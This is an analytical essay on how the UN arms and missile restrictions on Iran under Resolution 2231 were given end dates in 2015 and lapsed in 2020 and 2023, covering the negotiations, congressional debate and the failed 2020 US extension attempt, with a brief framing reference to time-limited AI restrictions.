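# Sunset clauses in the Iran deal: how the UN arms and missile restrictions expired in 2020 and 2023, and what this suggests for time-limited restrictions on AI

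## What did the UN restrict, and when was each restriction due to end?

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme that Iran reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Six days later the United Nations Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which also kept limits on Iran's arms trade and ballistic missiles but gave each an end date. The arms limits ended on 18 October 2020 and the missile limits on 18 October 2023. A provision that ends a rule on a set date, unless someone acts to keep it, is usually called a sunset clause.

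By 2020 the deal was already failing. President Trump had pulled the United States out in May 2018, and Iran had begun to breach its own commitments in July 2019, according to the timeline in The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. The limits still expired on schedule. Anyone who wants to restrict artificial intelligence for a fixed number of years also has to choose the end date without knowing what the world will look like by then, and the Iran deal is a well-documented example of what can happen.

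### What the Security Council can order

The Council's power to impose sanctions comes from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Once the Council determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, it may decide under Article 41 on measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade, transport or communications. In practice it has mostly moved to narrower measures. The UN's *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* lists arms embargoes, travel bans and financial restrictions among them.

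A decision under Article 41 binds every member of the UN, because Article 25 obliges members to accept and carry out what the Council decides. The Council can also "call upon" states to do something, which in the Iran resolutions is a request. A state that ignores the request may look bad but has not broken a legal obligation.

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the other ten are elected for limited terms. A sanctions resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member, but no elected member, can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain and let it pass, according to the United Nations' *Voting System*.

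The Council also needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to change or stop a measure it has already adopted. End dates matter so much because they determine which states must meet that requirement. A measure without an end date continues unless the states that want it gone can win the vote. If the measure has an end date, the states that want it to continue must win the vote instead, and any permanent member can ensure that it expires by vetoing an extension.

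### The open-ended measures of 2006 to 2010

The Council first demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which produces reactor fuel and, taken further, material for a bomb. Iran continued, and in December 2006 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737. The resolution required all states to stop supplying Iran with goods that could help it enrich uranium or build "nuclear weapon delivery systems", which in practice means missiles (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment*, 2006). It also froze the assets of listed people and companies.

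The Council restricted conventional arms next, in stages. *Arms embargoes against Iran*, an explainer from Harvard's Belfer Center, criticises public debate for conflating the restrictions on arms going to Iran, on arms coming from Iran, and on missiles. The criticism is fair, because the Council adopted the three at different times and with different force.

The first arms ban covered exports from Iran. In Resolution 1747 of March 2007, again unanimous, the Council decided that Iran "shall not supply, sell or transfer" any arms, and that other states must not buy them. For sales to Iran, the Council only called for "vigilance and restraint" over seven kinds of heavy weapon, according to the text in the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007). A third resolution, in March 2008, added a ban on travel by listed individuals.

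In June 2010, Resolution 1929 replaced the Security Council's non-binding call on arms sales with a binding ban. The Council also ordered Iran to stop all activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons, and set up a panel of experts to monitor how states carried out the sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) records twelve votes in favour, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining. Neither opponent was a permanent member, so neither could veto the resolution.

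These measures had no end date, and lifting them depended on Iran's conduct. In Resolution 1747 the Council undertook to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment, and to terminate them once the Council determined that Iran had fully complied with the Council and with the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Because the Council had to make that determination by vote, any permanent member that was not persuaded could keep the sanctions in place for as long as it liked.

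### The 2015 deal and Annex B

Under the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection by the IAEA. In return, the other parties undertook to end the UN sanctions and lift the American and European sanctions connected with the nuclear programme. When the Council voted, the American ambassador, Samantha Power, said the deal would cut Iran's centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) by two thirds and remove 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of the product. Both caps were due to end in January 2031, according to The Iran Primer, but Iran's pledge never to seek or acquire a nuclear weapon had no end date.

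The JCPOA does not mention ballistic missiles, as the Wisconsin Project's *What the Iran Deal Says (and Doesn’t Say) about Iran’s Ballistic Missiles* points out. The arms and missile limits are in Annex B of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which is a statement by the six powers and the EU, but not Iran. Annex B acquired legal force through paragraph 7 of the resolution, in which the Council, acting under Article 41, terminated the earlier sanctions resolutions and ordered all states to comply with most of Annex B "for the duration specified in each paragraph".

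Both steps took effect only when the IAEA reported, on 16 January 2016, that Iran had carried out its first nuclear commitments. However, the time limits were counted from 18 October 2015, which the JCPOA calls Adoption Day. The "five years" of the arms embargo therefore included only four years and nine months under Annex B, and the old bans applied until then.

The main provisions are listed below. All of the restrictions except the one in paragraph 2 could also end early, as explained later.

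| Paragraph of Annex B | What it covered | Legal force | Latest end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nuclear and dual-use goods for Iran, with related services and investment | Binding: Council approval in advance for most items | 18 October 2025 |
| 3 | Iran's own activity with ballistic missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches | Non-binding call | 18 October 2023 |
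| 4 | Missile-related goods and technology going to or from Iran, with related training and finance | Binding: Council approval case by case | 18 October 2023 |
| 5 | Sales to Iran of battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles or missile systems, with spare parts and training | Binding: Council approval case by case | 18 October 2020 |
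| 6(b) | Arms of any kind coming from Iran | Binding: ban unless the Council decides otherwise | 18 October 2020 |
| 6(c) and 6(d) | Freeze on the assets of listed people and entities, and a ban on making funds available to them | Binding | 18 October 2023 |
| 6(e) | Ban on travel by listed individuals | Binding | 18 October 2020 |

On the first of these dates the arms embargo and the travel ban ended together. The second, 18 October 2023, has the name Transition Day. On the third, Termination Day, Resolution 2231 itself was to end and the Council was to drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2017), a briefing for member states, has the same calendar. (The Iran Primer puts the end of the resolution in January 2026. That is a slip: the ten years run from Adoption Day.)

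Paragraph 5 allowed a state to sell Iran tanks if the Council agreed beforehand, so the rule for sales to Iran was formally a licensing system, although people usually call paragraphs 5 and 6(b) an embargo. Approval needed nine votes and no veto, so the United States, Britain or France could each block any sale alone, and the rule differed little in practice from the flat ban of 2010. Paragraph 6(b), which restricted exports from Iran, covered more types of weapon. It applied to rifles, for example, whereas paragraph 5 covered only the seven heavy categories and related items. The export rule also bound Iran as well as its customers, because Annex B defines "all States" as all states "without exception".

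Proposals to supply missiles or heavy arms failed unless the Council approved them, but nuclear purchases could go ahead without a Council vote. A state sent its proposal to the Council, and the Joint Commission, a body of the deal's parties, reviewed it. If the Commission recommended approval, the recommendation took effect automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Governments had designed this channel to let trade through. States submitted 18 proposals in the first year and a half, and 12 of them had been approved by July 2017. An answer typically took 46 days.

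Paragraph 4 relied on the list of sensitive missile goods kept by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among supplier states. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons proliferation, thought the safeguards on these goods were weak. Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where it used the most sensitive nuclear imports, but for missile technology it only had to give the seller "appropriate end-user guarantees". Parts for a space launcher, for example, might end up in a missile without anyone checking.

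### Two changes of wording on missiles

Governments argued for years over paragraph 3. In 2010 the Council wrote that it "decides that Iran shall not" engage in any work on ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". In 2015 it changed the wording so that Iran "is called upon not to undertake" activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons".

The first change clearly removed the obligation. When the Council gave Annex B its force, it said that states "shall comply" with paragraphs 2, 4, 5 and 6, and "are called upon to comply" with paragraph 3 and with paragraph 7, which concerns cargo inspections. Tasnim's *Parts of UNSC Resolution Regarding Iran's Missile Program Non-Binding* (2015) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, made the same point on television the night of the vote. Under the old wording, the UN's panel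 of experts had concluded that Iran's launches of Shahab-1 and Shahab-3 missiles in July 2012 violated a Council resolution. From January 2016, no binding rule prohibited such a launch, and the panel no longer existed because its mandate had ended with the old resolutions.

The second change, from "capable" to "designed to be capable", is harder to interpret. The new wording might still describe only what a missile can do, or it might bring in what the designer intended. Iran took the second view from the start. Tasnim's *Iran* (2015) reports Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif telling parliament that his negotiators had pushed hard for the word "designed" and that Iran had no missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons. Iran Watch's *Iran Statement Following UNSC Resolution 2231 Endorsing JCPOA* (2015) gives the government's formal position that the missiles are for defence and so fall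 entirely outside the resolution.

The two readings came into conflict almost at once, when Iran tested a new long-range missile in October 2015. NDTV reported that Zarif responded to protests by saying the test had nothing to do with Resolution 2231, while Power called the missile "inherently capable of delivering a nuclear weapon" and the launch a clear violation. They were partly addressing different questions, because the old resolutions stayed in force until January 2016. The 2010 ban therefore still bound Iran at the time of the test, whatever the newer text meant.

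In April 2020, Iran put a military satellite into orbit with a rocket called the Qased. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3, the European states party to the deal) then set out the Western reading of paragraph 3 in a letter that the United Nations circulated as *Letter dated 3 June 2020* (2020). On their reading, the paragraph covers any missile that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The E3 describe these figures as the recognised minimum weight of a nuclear warhead and the distance the attacker needs for its own safety. They take "designed to be capable" to mean having that capability through technical design, "regardless of claimed intent". The Qased's first stage was a Shahab-3, which the E3 classed as nuclear-capable, so on their reading the launch came under paragraph 3.

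Both readings have a weakness. If Iran's own account of its intentions settles the matter, paragraph 3 could never have applied to any missile Iran chose to build, and it is hard to believe that six governments wanted a sentence with no content. But on the E3's reading, the words "designed to be" add almost nothing to the 2010 text, and Zarif plainly thought he had won something by getting them in. The wording favours the E3's reading, though not decisively. Zarif's version for parliament was "designed to carry nuclear warheads", but the resolution refers to missiles designed to be *capable* of delivering nuclear weapons. An engineer can design a rocket to carry half a tonne over 300 kilometres without considering what the payload will be.

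The meaning of "designed" mattered less than the volume of letters suggests. Because paragraph 3 was a call rather than a binding rule, the E3 never went beyond describing Iran's launches as "inconsistent with" it, a phrase they used again in the United Nations' *Letter dated 31 January 2022* (2022). In the 2020 letter they kept the stronger word, "breach", for Iran's transfers of missile technology to others in the region, where the rules were binding. The definition put no duty on Iran, but it did affect what foreign suppliers could lawfully do, because paragraph 4 required Council approval for any foreign technology, training or money related to "the activities described in paragraph 3".

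### How the clock worked

Each arms and missile limit ran until its fixed date or until the IAEA reported its Broader Conclusion on Iran, "whichever is earlier". The Broader Conclusion is a finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, which means inspectors have found no sign of hidden nuclear activity and no misuse of what the country has declared. A report in June 2018, for example, would have ended both the five-year arms embargo and the eight-year missile restrictions that day. The IAEA made no such report before the fixed dates, so each limit ended on its fixed date.

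Good conduct could therefore end a restriction early, but nothing in the formula could extend one past *D*. Even if Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors or enriched uranium beyond its limits, the arms embargo would still end on 18 October 2020. Only the resolution's snapback procedure could halt the scheduled endings, and it would do so by restoring all the pre-2015 sanctions, not by extending the newer limits.

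The test for ending the arms embargo early was also odd, because it depended on a finding about nuclear material. Under the text, Iran could have broken the embargo by shipping weapons all over the region and still qualified for an early end to it with a clean nuclear record. This test makes some sense because the Council had imposed all the limits in resolutions about the nuclear programme, but it makes less sense as a way of deciding when it is safe to let a country trade in arms.

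The nuclear purchasing rules were more cautious. After an early Broader Conclusion, states would no longer have needed the Council's approval in advance, but they would still have had to give ten working days' notice of every transfer until October 2025. The arms and missile restrictions had no intermediate stage and went from case-by-case approval to no UN control in one step.

The last paragraph of Annex B allowed any party to the deal to ask the Joint Commission to review, at a ministerial meeting, how long the provisions should last. The Commission could then make a recommendation to the Council, but only by consensus, and Iran was a member. Extending the arms embargo this way would therefore have required Iran's consent, followed by nine votes in the Council and no veto from a permanent member. The Council could also have passed an extension without the Commission or Iran's agreement,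 but Russia or China could still have vetoed it.

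## Why were the restrictions given end dates?

In 2015 Iran, Russia and China wanted the UN limits on arms and missiles to end along with the nuclear sanctions. The United States, Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep them. The two groups settled on five years for arms and eight for missiles. American officials who later defended the compromise explained why the restrictions had to have end dates, but said very little about why the periods were five and eight years.

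### The last days in Vienna

The negotiators missed their own deadline of 30 June 2015. In early July the six powers had still not agreed on the Security Council resolution that would lift the UN sanctions, according to RFE/RL (2015), a broadcaster funded by the American government. The talks reached a second deadline on 7 July, and the negotiators "stopped the clock" so they could keep talking. Al-Monitor reported that the six were divided over the arms embargo and that Russia insisted states should be free to sell arms to Iran.

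Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, left Vienna that day with eight or nine issues still open. In *Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's Remarks on Nuclear Talks in Vienna* (2015), he said the arms embargo was the only major sanctions problem left. Two days later, in *Secretary Kerry's Update on the EU/P5+1 Ongoing Negotiations with Iran* (2015), the American secretary of state, John Kerry, reported real progress but warned that the United States would not negotiate forever. A third deadline, 10 July, passed. According to a White House briefing printed in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015), the parties settled the text of the resolution, including the arms and missile limits, in the middle of the night before they announced the deal on 14 July.

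*Iranian Background Briefing on Nuclear Talks* (The Iran Primer, 2015) transcribes a 6 July session in which an Iranian official put Tehran's case to reporters. The official said there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the arms embargo had any relation to the nuclear issue. The official also argued that the Council should never have taken up Iran's case and that its sanctions were illegal and unjust, so a nuclear settlement had to bring "a fundamental shift" in how the Council treated Iran. When a reporter pointed out that many Americans and Europeans also thought the embargo had nothing to do with the nuclear issue, the official asked why they had put it into a nuclear resolution.

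Russia and China supported Iran. Lavrov also argued that the region's states needed to unite against terrorism and that Iran needed weapons to fight it.

The Western governments argued against lifting the limits at once because Iran was arming Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Houthis in Yemen and the government of Bashar al-Assad in Syria. Kerry told Congress two weeks later that doing so would have been "unconscionable" given this behaviour.

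Both sides agreed that the arms embargo had little to do with uranium. Iran concluded that the embargo should end along with the nuclear resolutions, while Western governments thought a nuclear settlement gave no reason to drop it. The West had the better argument about the danger, but Iran's legal argument had some merit. The Security Council had imposed the limits in resolutions about the nuclear programme, and a separate embargo based on Iran's conduct in the region would have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

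### What the old resolutions had promised

On the day the deal was announced, Kerry (2015) said in *Secretary of State John Kerry's Remarks on Nuclear Deal With Iran* that three of the seven negotiating states wanted no embargo at all and four wanted it to continue. The three could have "said no deal and walked away", so he regarded five more years of a binding embargo as a significant achievement.

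Kerry then conceded a point to the other side. By his account, the Council had said in Resolution 1929, the 2010 sanctions resolution, that it would lift sanctions if Iran merely came to negotiate, "not even get a deal". Iran had now negotiated and made a deal. He later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Iran had "a very legitimate argument" on this point.

President Obama was more cautious than Kerry, whose version required only talks. In the White House's *Press Conference by the President* of 15 July 2015, Obama said that under the original resolution "you could argue" the prohibitions should go once an agreement gave assurance that Iran had no nuclear weapon. Neither version fits easily with Resolution 1747 of 2007, which had tied any relief to a halt in enrichment, and the 2015 deal let Iran go on enriching. Iran could fairly say that the Council had always meant the sanctions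 to end, but Kerry conceded more than the 2007 terms would have required.

His account of the embargo's origin was also too generous. At an event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the Iran Nuclear Accord*, he said that Susan Rice, the American ambassador to the UN in 2010, had "slipped the arms embargo thing in at the very last minute". This can only be true of the binding ban on selling heavy weapons to Iran, because the ban on Iran's own arms exports was already three years old by then.

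### Why five years, and why eight?

Lavrov gave the most specific account of the bargaining, reported in Reuters' *Russia's Lavrov says arms delivery to Iran possible if UN authorises it* (2015). He said on 14 July that Russia and China had wanted the arms embargo to be among the first measures lifted, while the West "initially insisted" on eight or even ten years. According to him, Iran had "the final say" and accepted five years, and Russia and China supported that decision.

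Lavrov had reason to present the outcome this way, because it made the concession Iran's rather than Moscow's. But Kerry gave the House committee much the same account. He said that one side wanted the limits lifted immediately, the other did not, and "the compromise was the 5 and 8". American officials said in the briefing printed by The Iran Primer that Obama had wanted the limits to last for "a substantial period of time". They had stated that position in Lausanne, where the parties agreed the outline of the deal in April, without specifying a number of years.

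A technical case for five years might have started from how long Iran would need to rebuild its air force, or how long the Gulf states would need to put missile defences in place. The officials said they would use the time to strengthen the Gulf states, but they did not estimate how much time that would take. Obama came closest to giving a reason. He said the United States had been willing to accept "only" five years partly because it had other legal powers to stop Iranian arms shipments. That explains why he could accept a short embargo, but not why it should last five years rather than three or seven.

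The evidence on the missile limits is thinner, because Lavrov's remark about eight or ten years concerned only arms. The American officials said that their partners had differed on missiles and that many people had expected no missile restrictions at all. Representative Eliot Engel, the senior Democrat on the House committee, mentioned that Iran's development of advanced centrifuges would also be limited for eight years. The negotiators may simply have reused that term for missiles, though none of the officials gave this as the reason. The longer term also came with the weaker wording on Iran's own missile work.

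### Why the limits went into the resolution

Iran said before the deal that the arms embargo "should not be part of the JCPOA", and formally it was not, since the limits appear only in Annex B of Resolution 2231.

Araqchi, the deputy foreign minister, said in his television interview on 20 July that Iran had told the Americans it would accept no agreement under which the embargoes on weapons and missiles continued. He said the six powers eventually replied that they would put the issue into the Security Council resolution instead. He acknowledged that the resolution imposed an arms embargo for five years. The translation is by MEMRI, a research institute that monitors Middle Eastern media and was critical of the deal.

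The arrangement suited both sides. Lavrov had said in Vienna that each party was looking for a politically advantageous "wrapping" for the agreement. Iran's negotiators needed one because hardliners at home were already complaining that the team should not be discussing missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing Iran's Ballistic Missiles in the JCPOA and UNSC Resolution* (2015) quotes one of these hardliners. The Americans got limits that bound every UN member.

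MEMRI concluded that Iran had insisted on the separation because it meant to violate the limits. It cites Foreign Minister Zarif, who said in August 2015 that violating the JCPOA had consequences "while violating UNSCR 2231 has no consequences". MEMRI goes too far when it argues that the resolution was not binding, because most of Annex B did bind Iran and every other state.

Zarif's remark was partly true, however. According to the Arms Control Association, the sanctions could return in the event of "significant non-performance" of Iran's commitments under the JCPOA. The arms limits were not among those commitments. Engel raised this problem with Kerry, asking whether shipping weapons to Hezbollah before the embargo expired would violate the JCPOA, and whether the snapback of sanctions would apply. Kerry turned to other questions, and Engel's time ran out before he got an answer.

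### The argument in Washington

In the week before the deal, General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "under no circumstances should we relieve pressure on Iran" over ballistic missiles and arms trafficking. The US government still agreed to end dates for both sets of limits.

Senator John McCain, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, read Dempsey's words back when he opened a hearing on 29 July (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Impacts of the Joint Comprehensive Plan*, 2015). He said the embargo had significantly hurt Iran's ability to modernise its ageing military. After the fifth year, he said, Iran could buy fighter aircraft, attack helicopters and warships, which Russia and China were eager to sell. After the eighth, it could legally obtain technology for intercontinental missiles. It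 would also have billions of dollars from sanctions relief to spend. His strongest argument was that American military force was the final guarantee if Iran ever broke its nuclear promises, and a better-armed Iran would make that force "far costlier to employ".

Obama had answered a question about Dempsey's testimony on 15 July. The United States was not taking the pressure off, he said, because it would still have other legal authorities "whether it's six years from now or 10 years from now". His officials listed them in the briefing that The Iran Primer printed:

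- UN restrictions on sending weapons to Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon, Sudan, Libya and North Korea
- the Missile Technology Control Regime
- the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which more than 100 countries cooperate to stop dangerous shipments
- American laws and executive orders that allow sanctions on people who trade in missile technology or weapons

The list is a reasonable answer to the worry that Iranian weapons would reach Hezbollah or the Houthis, but not to McCain's main complaint, which was about weapons going *to* Iran. Nothing on it would have barred Russia under international law from selling Iran a squadron of fighters. American sanctions could punish the seller, but Russia and China had no duty to respect them. The list also omits Syria, although Engel had warned that Iran could legally ship weapons to Assad once the embargo expired.

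Obama also argued that the bans had always depended on enforcement. In the press conference published by the White House, he said Hezbollah had acquired its missiles despite the law because nobody had enough intelligence or capacity to stop the shipments. By this reasoning, better interception would help more than a longer ban. The argument is persuasive for rockets, which smugglers can hide in cargo, but much less so for tanks and combat aircraft, which governments buy openly and which require spare parts and training. The embargo limited imports mainly by stopping sellers from offering weapons at all, and better intelligence would not have the same effect.

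The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015) records in full the sharpest exchange, which took place on 28 July. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman, said that Russia had secured the lifting of the missile sanctions on Iran's behalf, and asked Kerry: "Why did we concede on that?" Kerry replied that the United States had conceded nothing and had "won a victory". When Royce objected that Iran would get the missile in eight years, Kerry said, "But they don't." Royce corrected himself, saying that Iran would at least be able to buy the technology then. Kerry replied, "Actually, they can't," citing the Missile Technology Control Regime and an executive order.

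Royce had the stronger argument. An informal arrangement among suppliers cannot forbid a state from making a sale, and an American order binds only Americans, although it can deter others. Royce said Russia had pushed for the change for a reason. Kerry answered that Russia did not want the UN component, which supported Royce's point that it mattered.

Royce and McCain were less accurate about the timing. Royce called the end dates a "late concession", and McCain blamed "last-minute concessions". The number of years did come late, but if the White House officials' account is right, they had accepted from the very beginning that the limits would end, and the only issue was *when*. Engel, though, had understood that the arms and missile sanctions were not on the table. He argued that if Iran's weapons were outside the scope of the talks, changes to the sanctions on them should have been too.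 Richard Haass, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, made the same complaint to Kerry on 24 July, asking why the agreement had grown to include arms sales, which helped Iran, but not American prisoners or Iranian support for terrorism.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on McCain's committee, defended the narrow focus. He said Cold War treaties had capped the nuclear arms race without requiring the Soviet Union to renounce communism or its support for insurgencies. The administration argued that a nuclear weapon would make everything Iran did more dangerous, so preventing one had to come first. That ranking of threats is hard to fault. It justifies conceding something in exchange for the nuclear limits, but it does not settle whether lifting the arms embargo was the right concession.

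### Temporary limits on a permanent problem

The end dates on arms and missiles were part of a larger dispute, because most of the nuclear limits were temporary too. Royce told the House committee that the deal gave Iran "permanent sanctions relief for temporary nuclear restrictions" and called ten years "a flash in time". Engel was more troubled that Iran could enrich uranium without limit after the fifteenth year, and he asked whether the deal was "just pushing the pause button".

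When Kerry said on the day the deal was announced that "this agreement has no sunset", he meant the inspections, some of which were permanent. In the same speech he listed limits of 10, 15 and 25 years. The deal was meant to raise Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from about two months to a year. Under questioning from Haass, Kerry accepted that this time would shrink again after the first decade.

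Kerry mainly defended the end dates by comparing the deal with having no deal. He told the House committee that anyone who rejected the deal because of what might happen in year 15 should remember that without a deal "year 15 or 20 starts tomorrow". Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and enough enriched uranium, if refined further, for ten to twelve bombs. Fifteen years of limits would give inspectors time to learn about the programme, and Iran might change. Kerry said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he was not betting on such a change, but that "over 15 years things happen in countries". Obama added that a later president would have all the same options, including force, and would know far more about the programme.

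This is a good argument when applied to the nuclear limits. The Council had been demanding since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, and Iran had ignored it, so a cap that Iran would observe for fifteen years was an improvement.

The argument does not apply to the arms embargo. The UN already had an arms ban with no end date, and McCain credited it with holding back Iran's military, which implies that other states were largely obeying it on heavy weapons. Without a deal, that ban would have remained in force until the Council voted to lift it, and the United States could veto that vote. The deal therefore made a permanent arms ban temporary, whereas the temporary nuclear limits were ones the West had lacked in practice.

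### Was a longer embargo available?

Kerry told the House committee that "no matter what was going to happen here", the United States was going to lose both the arms and the missile limits. That is wrong under the voting rules, for the reason just given. His claim is more plausible if he meant that no nuclear deal was possible unless the limits ended at some point. Iran called the Council's treatment of the country a matter of "paramount importance", and Araqchi said his side had threatened to walk away over the embargoes.

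It seems unlikely that Iran would have rejected the deal over a sixth or seventh year of an arms embargo it had lived with since 2010. Kerry spoke as if Iran, Russia and China could each have wrecked the deal, but by Lavrov's account Russia and China went along with whatever Iran accepted, which would mean the West had to persuade only Iran. Iran had already moved from no further embargo to five years. Its economy was about 20 per cent smaller than it would have been on its earlier growth path, according to the American treasury secretary, Jacob Lew, and it stood to regain access to more than $50 billion of its own money. Iran would almost certainly have refused a permanent embargo, or one that lasted until it stopped arming its allies. It might also have wanted concessions elsewhere in the deal in return for any extra years, and the public accounts do not reveal what it would have asked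 for.

Critics seldom argued for six or seven years instead of five. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, complained that critics either ignored the extension of the limits or objected that it was not permanent. Neither Royce in his exchange with Kerry nor McCain in his opening statement named a term he would have accepted. They compared five years with a permanent restriction, which Iran had refused.

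Some of them did describe an alternative to the deal as a whole. Royce recalled that the House had voted 400 to 20 for a sanctions bill that would have made Iran choose between its nuclear programme and economic collapse. He expected American sanctions to keep deterring foreign companies even if Congress rejected the deal. Ted Yoho, a Florida Republican, thought Iran would return to negotiations if the United States acted from strength. Lee Zeldin, a New York Republican, said the alternative was "a better deal", not war.

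Lew replied that other countries had agreed to costly sanctions only to stop the nuclear programme, and would "balk" if Washington now changed its terms. Those sanctions depended on China, India and others choosing to buy less Iranian oil. Kerry added that Iran had gone from 163 centrifuges to 19,000 while under pressure. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, called the idea of simply restarting the talks "monumentally naive". None of the three Republicans explained in those exchanges how they would keep the oil buyers on board, so they gave little reason to expect the better deal. But Royce was right that American sanctions had considerable force on their own.

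Obama also oversimplified when he told reporters that there were really only two alternatives, diplomacy or war. That may have been a fair description of the choice before Congress, which could only accept or reject the finished deal. But the negotiators in Vienna could have bargained over another year or two of the arms embargo without it leading to war.

Almost no one noticed a further assumption, that the UN could act again later. When a reporter asked Kerry on 14 July about the end of the embargo, he said the coming years would leave ample time to decide what to do next. But any new step at the UN would need the consent of Russia and China, which had wanted no embargo at all.

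## What happened when the arms embargo lapsed in 2020?

In the summer of 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend the arms embargo, and only one other member voted in favor. The embargo lapsed on 18 October 2020. Over the next five years Iran imported fewer heavy weapons than it had in the embargo's last five years, and it exported far more.

### The American draft

The Trump administration had left the deal in May 2018 but still wanted the arms limits to continue. In June 2020 it brought the Council a draft resolution to extend the embargo and add new sanctions. Other members made their opposition clear, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Rejects Iran Arms Embargo Extension*. On 11 August the administration proposed a much shorter draft without the new sanctions. Iran's ambassador to the UN, Majid Takht Ravanchi, complained that the Americans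 had cut thirteen pages to four short paragraphs without changing their aim.

He was right about the arms limits, at least. According to the UN's notice of the vote, the short draft would have kept three parts of Annex B in force until the Council decided otherwise: paragraph 5, on heavy weapons for Iran; paragraph 6(b), on arms of any kind from Iran; and paragraph 6(e), the travel ban. Washington wanted no end date rather than a later one, which would have allowed it to veto any attempt to lift the limits.

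The Council voted on the draft in writing because of the pandemic, and announced the result on 14 August. The United States and the Dominican Republic voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. The Iran Primer (2020) called the result one of Washington's worst diplomatic defeats ever. Russia and China had threatened to veto the draft, but it received only two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if neither country had a veto.

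The day after the vote, President Trump said, "We knew what the vote was going to be," and added that the United States would use the snapback procedure instead. In September, the United States declared the old UN sanctions restored, over the objections of other world powers, but the embargo still lapsed in October.

### Why Britain, France and Germany abstained

The E3 abstained even though they had said in June 2020 that the end of the embargo "would have major implications for regional security and stability". The American ambassador, Kelly Craft, quoted those words back to them after the vote. When they explained their abstentions, all three accused Iran of having already broken the arms limits by sending weapons to Yemen, Lebanon, Syria and Iraq.

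Britain said it did not support the draft because it "would not attract the support of the Council", and France and Germany gave much the same reason. The draft would have failed even with their three votes. If they had voted yes along with Belgium and Estonia, the other two European Union members on the Council, it would have had seven votes. Tunisia, a close security partner of the United States, would have made eight. Even with a ninth vote, the draft would have faced Russian and Chinese vetoes.

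A yes vote from the E3 would therefore have achieved nothing in the Security Council and could have damaged relations with Iran. Ravanchi called the timetable for lifting the arms limits "an inseparable part of the hard-won compromise" of 2015, and President Hassan Rouhani had threatened a "crushing" response to any extension. The E3 were still trying to bring Iran back within the nuclear limits it had been breaching since July 2019. Supporting an extension would have meant going back on a date they had agreed to, at the request of a government that had left the deal.

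In August 2020, the E3 still had inspections to protect. Iran had exceeded the deal's enrichment limits but was still applying its inspection terms. It stopped in February 2021, and the IAEA later told the Security Council that its monitoring had been "seriously affected" ever since. The E3 may also have been waiting for the American election in November, though none of the three mentioned this in public. The Democratic Party's draft platform called a return to the deal urgent.

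Kelly Craft, the US ambassador to the UN, complained that no Security Council member had argued on security grounds for letting Iran trade freely in arms. This was a fair criticism of the Europeans, who justified abstaining as a way to save the deal and did not argue that Iran could now be trusted with an open arms market. Israel and the six Gulf monarchies, the states most exposed to Iranian weapons, had all asked for the embargo to be extended. But five years into the deal, the end of the embargo was one of the few benefits Iran was still due to receive, and the E3 could not take it away and expect the rest of the deal to survive.

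France wanted to use the remaining two months to consider "all diplomatic options", and Germany said it had discussed several ways forward with other members. None of these options produced a replacement. A shorter extension, say of one year, might have won over some members that abstained, but Russia and China could have vetoed that too.

### The embargoes that stayed in force

Iran's foreign ministry called 18 October 2020, the day the UN arms embargo lapsed, "a momentous day for the international community", according to The Iran Primer. However, only the UN limits had ended. States and the European Union can impose sanctions under their own laws, and several had arms bans that did not depend on the UN's expiry dates.

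The EU kept its own arms embargo on Iran in 2020. It had adopted a full embargo in April 2007, two months after banning missile technology, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). GRIP, a Belgian research institute, dates the embargo from the missile technology ban in February 2007 and traces its current form to a 2010 Council decision. In 2023, when the UN missile restrictions were about to lapse, EU governments again chose to keep their measures, as Iran Daily's *EU maintains arms embargo on Iran* (2023) reported. Britain moved its version of the embargo into its own sanctions law at the end of 2020, when it stopped applying EU rules. The British embargo remained in force, according to the UK government's *Exporting to Iran through the Procurement Channel*, and British law also bans imports of Iranian arms.

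European companies were not going to sell Iran tanks or fighters anyway. Iran's main suppliers in the 1990s had been Russia and China, which had no embargoes of their own. The only remaining measure that could affect either country was American.

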